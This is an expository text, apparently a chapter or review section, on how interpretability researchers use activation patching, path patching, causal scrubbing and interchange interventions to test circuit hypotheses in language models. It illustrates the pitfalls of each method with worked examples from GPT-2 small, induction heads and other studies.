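Besides exaggerating partial recoveries, accuracy can make a gradual process look sudden. Suppose the wrong answer leads by 4.5 logits, and patching the last position recovers 1 logit after layer 11, 2 after layer 12 and so on, up to 5 after layer 15. Accuracy stays at 0 through layer 14 and jumps to 1 at layer 15. Each layer contributed equally, but layer 15 appears responsible for the entire recovery. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda prefer continuous scores when searching for components and reserve accuracy for checking a finished hypothesis.

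The logit difference can also be misleading, because it rises when a patch lowers the wrong answer's logit more than the right answer's. In the earlier landmark example, suppose a patch merely disrupts the Colosseum run, and the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" drop from 11 and 15 to 8 each. The difference rises from −4 to 0, compared with 6 in the Louvre run, so recovery is (0 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.4, even though the patch lowered the logit of "Paris" by 3. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the logits of the individual answers as well.

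A bad baseline can make almost any hypothesis look good. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues score a hypothesis by comparing its error with the error of the hypothesis that no route matters. If they measure error by the loss, the negative log probability of the correct answer, a confident model makes the second error enormous. Suppose the loss is 0.1 on the original prompt and 10 when every route receives another prompt, because the model then confidently gives that prompt's answer. A poor hypothesis that leaves the model tossing a coin between two answers has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Its score is

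$$1 - \frac{0.69 - 0.1}{10 - 0.1} = 0.94.$$

If the baseline were a coin toss, the same hypothesis would score 0. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest a baseline of this kind, such as the loss of a uniform guess. They also warn against averaging the losses before comparing them, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If a hypothesis raises the loss by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the averages show zero error, although the hypothesis is wrong on every prompt.

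Small denominators cause the opposite problem by making small differences look large. For arithmetic, Zhang and Nanda reproduced a very sharp peak with a score from earlier work that divides the gain in probability by the corrupted probability. If the corrupted probability is 0.0001, raising it to 0.005 gives a score of 49 and raising it to 0.01 gives 99, so a difference of half a percentage point between layers looks huge. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how models judge sources, limits extreme recovery values to the 5th and 95th percentiles because some prompts have almost no gap between the clean and corrupted runs. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) instead counts how often the patched model ranks the right text above the wrong one, which avoids the division but brings back the problem of thresholds.

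### Recent tests of the corrupted input

Comparisons since Zhang and Nanda's study give mixed results. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) tested models that read images and text. It found that patching highlighted late MLP layers when the image was corrupted with noise, but middle layers when the image was replaced with a similar one that differed in meaning.

By contrast, *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that its results hardly depend on the corruption. The study replaced the image given to Qwen3-VL-4B with random pixels, a black image or a white image, and patched the text positions at all layers. Accuracy on questions about spatial relations was 94.9%, 95.1% and 94.7%, respectively. On object recognition it was 81.9% with random pixels and 91.7% with either the black or the white image. Patching the text at every layer leaves the image very few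 routes to the answer, so we should expect similar results across corruptions under most mechanisms. All three corruptions also remove the whole picture, so the comparison is much narrower than one between noise and a meaningful replacement.

*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) tested several ways of altering repeated sequences in ESM-3, a language model for proteins. The choice of alteration affected the size of the circuits more than the mechanism they appeared to implement, and the circuits found with one kind of alteration were largely contained in those found with the others. A larger circuit may therefore mean only that the contrast between the original and altered sequences was broader.

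Even if the corruption method stays the same, different prompts can produce different circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) searched for circuits in GPT-2 small on 1,000 examples of subject–verb agreement. The circuits fell into two groups with almost no overlap, depending on how the prompts were worded. The study concludes that the model uses different circuits for different wordings.

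Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution about that inference in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits from five models for a simple copying task, varying only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits contained different connections, but those found with rare tokens also worked on common ones and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a real difference in small transformers trained to follow two separate rules.

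The group also found that a common way of scoring circuits had hidden how loosely the selected connections determine the mechanism. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, including those the search rejected. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. For the two wordings in GPT-2 small, the decisive test would be to run each circuit on the other wording with only its selected connections.

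## Patching single components and paths

The vector at the last position after GPT-2 small's final layer is a sum of 157 terms: the embedding and the outputs of 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. Replacing the whole sum must reproduce the donor's prediction, but replacing one head's output leaves most of the sum as it was in the recipient run, so the prediction changes only if the model has learned to rely on that head. If the prediction doesn't change, that is evidence that the head doesn't matter.

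Patching a single head is still coarse, because later components respond to the head's new output and the score combines all their responses. Path patching separates these responses by changing what one component passes to another while leaving its other connections unchanged.

### Mediation and amplification

Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that researchers can easily confuse when they patch components. In mediation, component A influences the output C only through other components, such as B. In amplification, A influences C directly, and B also reads from A and boosts the signal.

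Suppose A is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and B copies A. In the mediation network, another component D also copies A, and C = B + D. In the amplification network there is no D, and C = A + B. Denoising gives these recoveries:

| Patch | Mediation | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| only the route from A to B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| only the direct route from A to C | 0 | 0.5 |

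Patching A or B gives the same result in both networks, but patching the direct route gives different results. Patching D would also reveal the difference, but in a large model the researcher would have to find D first.

Patching paths also shows which component of the "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit depends on the word "Peace". Noising the embedding of "Peace" breaks the answer, but this doesn't show whether the attention head, the neuron, or both depend on the word. Denoising only the routes from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron restores the answer, so the head doesn't depend on "Peace". When noising instead, a researcher has to leave both of those routes clean, as well as the route from the head to the neuron.

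### From one sender to its receivers

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to find the circuit behind the name task, in which GPT-2 small picks "Mary" over the repeated "John". They chose one attention head as the sender and one or more receivers, which could be the queries, keys or values of later heads, or the final residual stream. The new prompt had the same structure but three unrelated names. Each experiment took four runs:

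1. Run the model on the new prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the original prompt and save those too.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sender set to its value from the new prompt and every other head frozen at its original value. Let the MLPs compute as usual, and record the values the receivers would take.
4. Run the original prompt once more with the receivers set to the recorded values. Let everything after them respond, and compare the logit difference with that of the untouched run.

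Freezing the other heads in the third run isolates the direct route from the sender to the receiver. If the sender also influences the receiver through a third head, that head keeps its original value and does not pass on the change. The MLPs are not frozen, so a route through an MLP still counts as direct as long as no other attention head lies in between.

The method noises a route, so the logit difference falls when that route is important. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 prompt pairs.

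### The indirect-object circuit

They started at the output and worked backwards, using the heads they had just found as the next receivers.

| Receiver | Senders with a large effect | Apparent role of the senders |
|---|---|---|
| final residual stream | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | copy the remaining name |
| final residual stream | 10.7, 11.10 | push against the remaining name |
| queries of the name movers | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | steer attention away from "John" |
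| values of those four heads | 0.1, 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 | detect that "John" has occurred before |
| keys of 5.5 and 6.9 | 2.2, 4.11 | record which token came before |

Noising whole heads also shows that the early ones matter, but not how they affect the output. Path patching showed that only a few heads in the last layers have a large direct effect. The heads that detect the repetition act through the four steering heads, a result that could have come out differently.

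To find out what information travels along these routes, Wang and colleagues replaced the steering heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45 when the altered sentence had random names in the same positions, and to −0.99 when it kept the same repeated name but swapped the positions of the first two names. The steering heads therefore pass on both where the repeated name first occurred and which name it is, and the position matters more.

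The resulting circuit of 26 heads covers 1.1% of all combinations of head and token position. When the researchers replaced all other head outputs with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. They left the MLPs intact, so this figure applies only to attention. Removing all MLPs after the first layer makes the model unable to do the task, so the circuit doesn't fully explain the computation.

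### Testing a whole set of paths

Wang and colleagues patch one path and check whether the model's performance drops. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead list the paths that matter, patch all the others, and expect performance not to drop.

The difficulty is that several paths may share an intermediate value, so changing it for one path changes it for all of them. Their solution is to copy every shared part of the computation until each path has its own copy of the input. The two-layer network used earlier to illustrate guaranteed success has four paths, and its output becomes

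$$G_T(x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3)+x_2\big)+f_0(x_1)+x_0.$$

When all four inputs are the same, this is the original network. To test a hypothesis, a researcher gives the important paths a reference input $x_r$ and all the others a counterfactual input $x_c$. For example, to test the claim that $f_1$ does not use the output of $f_0$, the researcher changes only $x_3$ to $x_c$. If $f_0$ doubles its input and $f_1$ squares its own, then with $x_r = 1$ and $x_c = 2$ the patched output is (4 + 1)² + 2 + 1 = 28. The original output for $x_r$ is 12, so the claim is false for this network.

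Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call the average error of a hypothesis $H$ its average unexplained effect:

$$\text{AUE}(H) = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r,x_c)\big)\right].$$

$G$ is the original network, $G_H$ is the network with the counterfactual input on the unimportant paths, and $\delta$ measures the difference between two outputs. The average total effect, or ATE, is the error of the hypothesis that no path matters. The two give the proportion explained:

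$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{AUE}(H)}{\text{ATE}}.$$

In the example, the unexplained effect is 28 − 12 = 16 and the total effect is 42 − 12 = 30, so the hypothesis explains 1 − 16/30 ≈ 47% of the total effect. A hypothesis scores below 0% if it does worse than the claim that nothing matters.

The hypothesis that all paths matter scores 100% by definition, so a high score is informative only if the hypothesis being tested excludes paths that could have mattered.

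All the unimportant paths receive the same counterfactual input. Suppose three components compute the same function and a later component averages their outputs. If each of the three received a different counterfactual input, the average may be a value that no input produces, and the later layers might react to it unpredictably. Sharing one counterfactual input avoids this because the average is then a value that the network produces on a real input.

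### Three refinements of an explanation of induction

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this method to test an explanation of induction, in which a model that has seen A followed by B predicts B when A appears again. For example, GPT-2 gives "athan" a much higher probability after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N" than after "N" alone.

The simplest explanation involves two heads. An early previous-token head stores at B's position the information that A came before it. At the second A, a later induction head attends to the position that holds this information and copies its token, B.

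The group studied a two-layer transformer with eight heads per layer and no MLPs. Attention patterns suggested that head 0.0 was a previous-token head and that heads 1.5 and 1.6 were induction heads. The group tested hypotheses on the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 web texts that the model had not seen in training, and measured error as the absolute change in the loss on each token. In the baseline, every path through the two induction heads received a different text. A hypothesis scores 0% if it is no better than this baseline, which amounts to claiming that the induction heads don't matter.

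The first hypothesis restricted the induction heads' inputs to what the simplest explanation requires. The queries could depend only on the embedding of the second A, the values only on the embedding of B, and the keys only on the previous-token head. The group tested each restriction separately and then all of them together.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
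| Simplest explanation | 48.7% | 53.3% | 64.1% | 28.2% |
| Tokens also pass through the first-layer heads | 72.6% | 55.8% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| Queries and keys also use recent tokens | – | – | – | 55.2% |
| Keys of head 1.5 also use B itself | – | – | – | 73.5% |

After the first failure, the group re-examined the attention patterns. Several first-layer heads attend strongly to their own position, so their output there is mostly a transformed copy of the current token. The induction heads could have learned to read this copy in addition to the embedding. Adding the corresponding paths raised the total to 48.6%.

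The keys hardly improved, even though they could now use all the first-layer heads. The same revision also excluded tokens before the first A, which suggested that those tokens carried useful information. The model might match longer patterns, such as two tokens in a row. Letting the queries and keys use the last three tokens raised the total to 55.2%.

For the third refinement, the group examined which tokens the hypothesis got wrong. The patched model often did worse on names that had already appeared, such as "Newport". The group proposed that head 1.5 also does "parroting", which is simpler than induction and makes a token more likely just because it occurred earlier, whatever came before it. In support of this, the second refinement left 24% of the effect unexplained on tokens where induction helps (0.219 of 0.907), but 54% on uncommon tokens that had already appeared (0.777 of 1.444).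 Letting the keys of head 1.5 depend on the token at B brought the total to 73.5%.

The rise from 28.2% to 73.5% is modest evidence by itself, because the refinements mostly added paths and adding every path would have given 100%. The failures are more informative because they show that the simplest explanation misses most of what these two heads do in this model. The pattern of errors also pointed to a second function missing from the hypothesis.

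### Causal scrubbing

A path hypothesis specifies which paths matter but not what information they carry. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a stricter method, related to path patching, that can test both. The researcher matches parts of the network to the steps of a simpler computation, and the method then makes every replacement that should leave the network's behavior unchanged if the match is correct.

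Suppose the input is three numbers, and the hypothesis is that activation A encodes only whether the first number is greater than 3. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both start with a number greater than 3, so if the hypothesis is right, swapping A between them should make no difference. Causal scrubbing works backwards from the output, replacing each activation the hypothesis interprets with one from a random input that agrees on the claimed property. Activations the hypothesis treats as irrelevant can be replaced with ones from any input. The method then compares the scrubbed model's average performance with the original's.

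If A encoded the exact number and the output depended on it, a path patch along the correct route would still pass, because A would keep its reference value. Scrubbing would replace the activation for 5 with the one for 8, and the output would change. Redwood Research acknowledges that some false hypotheses can still pass scrubbing.

A companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, applies the approach to the same kind of two-layer model. On tokens where induction was likely to help, giving the induction heads a different text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The simplest explanation recovered 35% of this difference. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 28.2%, because the tokens differ and because errors in opposite directions can cancel when average losses are compared.

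Three broader hypotheses restored 62%, 76% and 91%. The researchers found the last one too permissive, because it let several first-layer heads run without restriction. They then tested a more specific version, in which three of these heads contribute to the queries as if they always attended to the current token. It restored 86%, five percentage points less, but more possible results could have contradicted it. These experiments didn't use the stricter part of causal scrubbing, because they tested only which inputs mattered.

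### Size against recovery

Heimersheim and Nanda consider recovering 80% of a behaviour with 1% of the components more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%. A behaviour's survival is less surprising when a researcher keeps more of the network. In the earlier task where GPT-2 small continues a range of numbers, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recovered 72.8% of the effect by keeping two of the 144 heads, and 98.0% by keeping eight.

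A small circuit with high recovery can still be misleading. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with one about half the size that left out the backup heads and the two heads that lower the correct name's logit. The full circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's, while the smaller circuit's differed from the model's by only 0.1. The smaller circuit therefore scores better on both size and recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that a circuit that omits some helpful components and all the harmful ones can match the model because the omissions cancel out.

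Wang and colleagues' completeness test exposed the problem. The model did much better than the smaller circuit when they removed the same random sets or whole groups of heads from each. The 26-head circuit passed these tests, but a targeted search found sets whose removal left a gap between the model and the circuit of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. They also tested whether each head was needed. For every head, they found a set of other heads to remove first, so that removing the head itself then changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's total. This is a weak test because the researchers can pick the most favourable set for each head.

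Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, avoid choosing a single circuit size. They measure recovery with ten sizes of circuit, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and compute two scores from the resulting curve. One is the area under the curve, which rewards finding components that help. The other is the area between the curve and a recovery of 1, which rewards matching the model and should be as small as possible. The second score for the name task was:

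| Method for ranking connections | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Gradient-based approximation in several steps | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Simpler approximation, ranking whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 |

The random ranking shows how much of a score doesn't depend on ranking the connections well. If a method recovers nothing with half of the connections or fewer, it still scores 0.75 instead of 1, because recovery with all the connections is guaranteed to be 1 and the benchmark draws a straight line between measured sizes. Random rankings also score about 0.75.

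Whole components do worse than single connections partly because keeping a component means keeping all its outgoing connections. The result for exact patching is more surprising, because the gradient methods only approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is slow, and that the effect of removing one connection may not predict that of removing many. The second explanation fits the earlier backup heads and majority votes, but a method that considered many connections at once wasn't the best either.

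Harmful components also complicate this comparison. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that a method that correctly identifies these components will include them in its small circuits, because their effects are large. They lower the recovery of those circuits, so the method scores worse.

*MechRL* (2026) compares circuits that recover the behaviour equally well and treats the smaller one as better. It also replaces each circuit with a random one of the same size. If the random circuit recovers the behaviour too, the original result reflects how much of the network the researcher kept, and the particular connections explain little.

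### Circuits of equal size

Comparing circuits of the same size removes the trade-off, but other difficulties remain. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the better of two such circuits also gets the better result on a common score. The score measures how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the full model's when the excluded connections carry activations from other prompts. The researchers considered a circuit better if it reproduced the model's behaviour more often on unseen prompts, which for most tasks meant giving the same answer.

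Among circuits from four automatic search methods, the circuit that behaved worse on unseen prompts got the better score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. The group measured behaviour on those prompts with the same kind of replacement, so some of these reversals are disagreements between two imperfect measures, one that uses all the probabilities and one that mostly uses only the top answer. The percentages are therefore not the rate at which the better-scoring circuit has the wrong mechanism.

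A second experiment gives clearer evidence that replacement values affect the score. Geng and colleagues modified known circuits without changing their size and scored the same candidates with different replacement values. On a task of choosing a later year, the score ranked the worse circuit above the better one in 4.4% of pairs when the excluded connections carried activations from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they carried zeros. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the worse circuit trailed by an average of 25.5 percentage points. The circuits and their ranking on unseen prompts were the same both times, so the replacement values caused the difference.

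The group attributes such errors to a change in the inputs to the retained components. Restoring selected signals from the intact model reversed 96 of 100 persistent errors. This supports the explanation for those cases, but the group had selected both the errors and the signals, so 96% is not an estimate of how often the explanation applies.

### The costs of finer patches

Patching narrower sites involves many more comparisons. In GPT-2 small, a path at a single position can skip each attention layer or pass through one of its 12 heads, and then skip the MLP or pass through it. That gives 26 options per layer and 26¹² (about 95 quadrillion) paths through 12 layers. There are 28,512 routes even if the search is limited to those from one head to the queries, keys or values of a head in a later layer. If chance variation pushed one irrelevant route in 1,000 over the threshold, the search would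 produce about 29 false positives. Testing the selected routes on new prompts would remove most of these false positives.

Partial patches can also put the network in a state that no prompt would produce. In the name task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that noising the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact, and noising them alone lowered the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit had corrupted values, the same heads pushed towards the wrong name, and noising them as well raised the difference by 1.08. The 4.75 drop therefore partly reflects how the other heads react to an unusual mixture of clean and corrupted signals.

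The effects of different paths can cancel. Suppose one path adds 3 to the logit difference and another subtracts 3 on every prompt in the dataset. Patching either path alone has a large effect, but patching both has none, so the hypothesis that neither matters scores 100%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues accept this result for the prompts tested, because the two paths together don't affect the output there. The paths might not cancel on other prompts, and the hypothesis would then fail.

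## Swaps that must produce an answer neither prompt gives

Like causal scrubbing, an interchange intervention tests a claim about what an activation encodes. The researcher uses a proposed algorithm to predict the patched network's answer. The test is most informative when the predicted answer differs from the answers to both the recipient and donor prompts. In Gandikota and colleagues' picture experiment, for example, the patched model output a letter that was correct for neither prompt.

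### From an algorithm to a prediction

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. They propose that it first computes $S = x + y$ and then $S + z$. The test has four steps:

1. State the algorithm's intermediate variables, here $S$.
2. Match $S$ to a site in the network, such as a group of neurons.
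3. Swap $S$ in the algorithm. With recipient (1, 2, 3) and donor (4, 5, 6), $S$ becomes 9 and $z$ stays 3, so the algorithm predicts 12.
4. Copy the site's activations from the donor run into the recipient run, and check whether the network also outputs 12.

The recipient prompt's answer is 6 and the donor prompt's is 15. A patch that does nothing leaves the answer at 6, and a whole-state patch changes it to 15, so both fail a test that requires an answer neither prompt gives.

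This pair of inputs doesn't rule out some rival explanations. If the site held $y + z$, the swap would give 1 + 11, which is also 12, and $x + z$ would give 12 too. With (4, 6, 9) as the donor, the three hypotheses predict 13, 16 and 15. In a useful pair, the answer predicted by the proposed variable therefore differs from both original answers and from the answers predicted by other variables the site might hold.

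Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps that come out as predicted. For a set $D$ of recipient–donor pairs $(r, d)$, it is

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(r,d)\in D}\mathbf{1}\left[N_{L\leftarrow d}(r) = A_{V\leftarrow d}(r)\right].$$

$N_{L\leftarrow d}(r)$ is the network's answer on $r$ when site $L$ takes its value from $d$, and $A_{V\leftarrow d}(r)$ is the algorithm's answer when variable $V$ takes its value from $d$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if these answers agree and 0 otherwise. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a study of whether interpretability methods lead to a unique explanation, computes IIA separately for each variable. If every variable scores 1, every possible swap has the same effect in the network as in the algorithm, although in practice researchers test only a sample of swaps.

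### Are two pairs alike in the same way?

In the hierarchical equality task, the input is four symbols, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and the correct answer is the truth value of $(a = b) = (c = d)$. The answer is true if both pairs match or if neither does. Psychologists use versions of this task to test whether children and animals can recognise a relation between relations. The natural algorithm computes whether $a = b$ and whether $c = d$, then compares the two results.

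If the recipient is 1, 1, 2, 2, both equalities are true, so the answer is true. The table shows what should happen when only the left equality comes from the donor.

| Donor | Donor's left, right | Donor's answer | Predicted answer | Whole-layer swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | false, false | true | false | fails |
| 1, 2, 3, 3 | false, true | false | false | passes |
| 3, 3, 1, 2 | true, false | false | true | fails |
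| 3, 3, 4, 4 | true, true | true | true | passes |

With the first donor, the answer to both prompts is true, but combining a false left equality with a true right one must give false. A whole-layer swap returns the donor's answer, true, so it fails the test. With the second donor, the prediction equals the donor's answer, so a whole-layer swap passes in any network that solves the task, and passing doesn't show whether the network computes a left equality.

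The mix of pairs therefore determines how impressive an IIA is. If the four combinations of equalities are equally common, a whole-layer swap scores 50%. If a researcher draws each symbol at random from ten, only 10% of symbol pairs match. The recipient's and donor's right-hand equalities then agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so a whole-layer swap scores 82%, as does a patch with no effect. Using only donors like the first one would bring both scores to 0. But because there are only two possible answers, a patch that always reversed the recipient's answer would then score 100%, even though it fails on the third and fourth donors.

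A small network, adapted from one in Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, passes the test. ReLU is a function that turns negative numbers into 0. The first layer has four neurons:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(a-b),\quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(b-a),\quad h_3 = \text{ReLU}(c-d),\quad h_4 = \text{ReLU}(d-c).$$

Let $u = h_1 + h_2$ and $v = h_3 + h_4$, which are the distances between the symbols in each pair. The network answers true if

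$$y = |u - v| - 0.99\,(u + v)$$

is at most 0. For the recipient, all four neurons are 0 and $y = 0$, so the answer is true. For the donor 1, 2, 3, 4, $h_2$ and $h_4$ are 1 and $y = -1.98$, so the answer is again true. Copying only $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the donor gives $u = 1$ and $v = 0$, hence $y = 0.01$ and the answer false, as predicted.

The same swap fails one layer later. To compute $|u - v|$, the network needs a second layer with neurons for $\text{ReLU}(u-v)$, $\text{ReLU}(v-u)$, $u$ and $v$. The first two are 0 in both runs, and copying $u$ or $v$ only lowers $y$, so copying any combination of these neurons cannot produce false. A failed swap is evidence that the variable is not at that site, but the network may still compute it elsewhere.

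Geiger, Harding and Icard also describe a circuit that solves the task differently. It computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step, and computes the left equality without ever using it. A probe would find the left equality there, but swapping it changes nothing, so the circuit fails. (Re-describing the circuit's variables in a more complicated way can make it pass, a difficulty for learned alignment maps.)

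### Why the one-step algorithm always fits

The simplest algorithm for any task has only an input and an output. Suppose a researcher matches that output to a whole layer of a network. Swapping the algorithm's output predicts the donor's answer, and the network's wiring guarantees that patching the whole layer produces whatever the network outputs on the donor prompt. The IIA therefore equals the network's accuracy on the donor prompts, so every network that solves the task scores 100%, including one that has memorised a table of answers. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), a general theory of when an algorithm describes a network, classifies tests of input–output behaviour as the special case of a chain with two variables.

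Adding an intermediate step doesn't help if that step contains everything the answer depends on. For example, if a single variable stores both equalities and is matched to a whole layer, the predicted answer is again the donor's on every pair.

The claim becomes stronger when the algorithm has several variables at separate sites, because the researcher can then mix their values. In the equality task, the researcher could take the left equality from one donor, 1, 2, 3, 4, and the right equality from another, 5, 5, 6, 6. The predicted answer is then false, although the answer is true for both donors and for the recipient, 1, 1, 2, 2. A network that keeps only a finished answer at these sites cannot produce the right result for every such mixture.

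### Early experiments on language

Geiger, Richardson and Potts introduced the method in 2020 with the BERT experiment on word relations. The following year, Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied it to harder sentence pairs with quantifiers, adjectives and negation, labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral. The proposed algorithm moves up a tree, computing relations between words, then phrases, then sentences. In one simplified example, the recipient's label is entailment and the donor's is contradiction, but putting the donor's relation between the object phrases into the recipient should give neutral.

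BERT reached 88.5% accuracy on this task, and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word, reached 46.3%. The researchers applied the 2020 study's method to 1,000 examples, looking for the largest subset within which every swap came out as predicted. For almost every step of the algorithm, they found sizeable subsets for BERT and much smaller ones for the LSTM.

They required each set to include at least one swap that should change the recipient's answer. This excludes sets on which a patch with no effect would pass, but it is a weak requirement. It also allows swaps whose predicted answer is the donor's own.

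### Swapping "two days" without swapping "Monday"

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) used the design to study how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months, weekdays and hours. Suppose the donor question is which month comes three months after January, and the recipient question is which month comes one month after July. The unpatched answers are April and August.

| Variable swapped | Predicted answer |
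|---|---|
| number of months | October |
| starting month | February |
| answer | April |

Only the first two predictions differ from both original answers. The third is the one-step case, which any patch close enough to the output will satisfy.

For weekdays, the group copied the whole residual stream vector at the last token. In one swap at layer 15, the donor prompt was about two days after Monday (Wednesday) and the recipient prompt was about five days after Thursday (Tuesday). The patched model answered "Saturday", which is two days after Thursday. Such swaps succeeded 81% of the time. If the vector had carried the donor's finished answer, they would have succeeded only when both prompts started from the same day, or about one time in seven.

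Patching a whole vector could transfer a single variable because the patch covered only one position. At layer 15, the last position already held the number of days but not yet the starting day, which later attention heads copied from the recipient's prompt. From about layer 18, patching the same position produced the donor's answer. A whole-vector patch at the last position could not swap the starting day alone at any layer, because the number of days reached that position first.

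The group then tested which kind of addition the model uses. To find the month six months after August, it could count around a twelve-month circle and get 2, for February, directly, or it could compute 6 + 8 = 14 and then convert the result to a month. The researchers patched from month questions into ordinary sums, copying only a learned part of the vector at layer 18. The patched model should answer 2 under the first account and 14 under the second. It gave the full sum in over 60% of cases and never answered with a month. This is good evidence for the second account, although the count includes answers that were too large by exactly 100, such as 114, which the group had not expected.

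The weekday version is less convincing because the model's answers matched the prediction only if Monday counted as 5 instead of 1, and the researchers adopted this numbering after seeing the results. A prediction adjusted in this way is weaker evidence for an algorithm than a prediction fixed in advance. However, the researchers then used the new numbering to predict the results of patches in the opposite direction, from sums to weekdays, and it worked reasonably well.

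### When the prediction and the donor's answer coincide

Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, studied a variable that the prompt never states, the language of a passage. Qwen3.6-27B (64 layers) read a short passage and a table that assigned a letter to each of four languages, and had to give the letter for the passage's language. Each prompt had its own random table. Mazaheri copied the residual stream at the last several tokens from a donor prompt to a recipient prompt. If the patch carries the language, the model should answer with the letter that the recipient's table assigns to the donor's language.

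For example, suppose the recipient's passage is Swedish and its table gives V for Swedish, Z for Turkish and K for Japanese. The donor's passage is Turkish, and its table gives K for Turkish. A patch that transfers the passage's language should make the model answer Z, whereas copying the donor's finished answer would give K.

A patch that only disrupts the computation can also make the model output the predicted letter, about a quarter of the time if the model guesses among the four. Mazaheri therefore subtracted the average rate of the two unrelated letters from the rate of the predicted one. An earlier analysis used the unpatched run as the baseline and produced six false positives.

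The corrected score was near zero up to layer 33 and rose to between 0.30 and 0.40 at layer 39, depending on how Mazaheri paired the prompts. It was still positive at layer 57, but it no longer meant the same thing. According to Mazaheri, patches from layer 51 onwards copy the donor's nearly finished computation, so the model outputs the donor's own letter even though the patch doesn't carry the language.

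This can look like success because the prediction equals the donor's own answer in some pairs. In a sample of 60 pairs, it did so in 8. Mazaheri gives the success rates with and without them, from which one can work out the counts:

| Layer | All 60 pairs | The 8 coinciding pairs | The other 52 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 26 (43%) | 3 | 23 (44%) |
| 48 | 29 (48%) | 4 | 25 (48%) |
| 57 | 22 (37%) | 7 | 15 (29%) |

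At layer 39, the coinciding pairs make no difference. At layer 57, the patch succeeds on seven of the eight coinciding pairs, but on the other pairs it does little better than guessing among four letters. Eight pairs is a small sample, but this is the pattern we would expect if the patch were copying a finished answer.

Mazaheri also treats low accuracy on the recipient's own question as a warning sign. This accuracy was 0.55 at layer 39 and about 0.2 from layer 48. The drop alone is ambiguous, because a perfect swap would reduce the accuracy to zero, but the letters that replaced the correct one help to interpret it. The reported figures imply that the two unrelated letters received at most about 10% of answers at layer 39 and roughly 30–45% from layer 48, so the later patches did much more damage.

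### A donor's entity and a recipient's operation

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) examines looped transformers, which send their activations through the same few layers repeatedly. The input was a starting entity followed by a list of relations, which the model had to follow in order through a network of facts. In one of the two models, the position where the answer appears seemed to hold the current entity, and each pass through the layers seemed to apply the next relation to it.

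If so, replacing the vector at that position with one from a donor whose current entity is $e$ should make the model output $r(e)$, where $r$ is the recipient's next relation. The model did this in 100% of cases at the 5th relation, 93.8% at the 11th, and 95.2% at the 14th, which is beyond the maximum of 11 relations in its training inputs.

The researchers counted only pairs for which $r(e)$ differed from the recipient's own next entity. This filter keeps pairs where the donor's next relation is also $r$, so $r(e)$ is the donor's own next entity. Such pairs would have to be very common to explain success rates above 90%.

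The relation could also be swapped separately. When the researchers replaced a relation token's state with its state from an earlier pass, the model applied the previous relation again, this time to the current entity, in 58 of 58 cases within the trained length and 54 of 59 beyond it. Together, the two kinds of swap support the view that the model uses an algorithm with separate variables for the entity and the operation. Liang and colleagues caution that swapping a whole vector may transfer other properties along with the entity.

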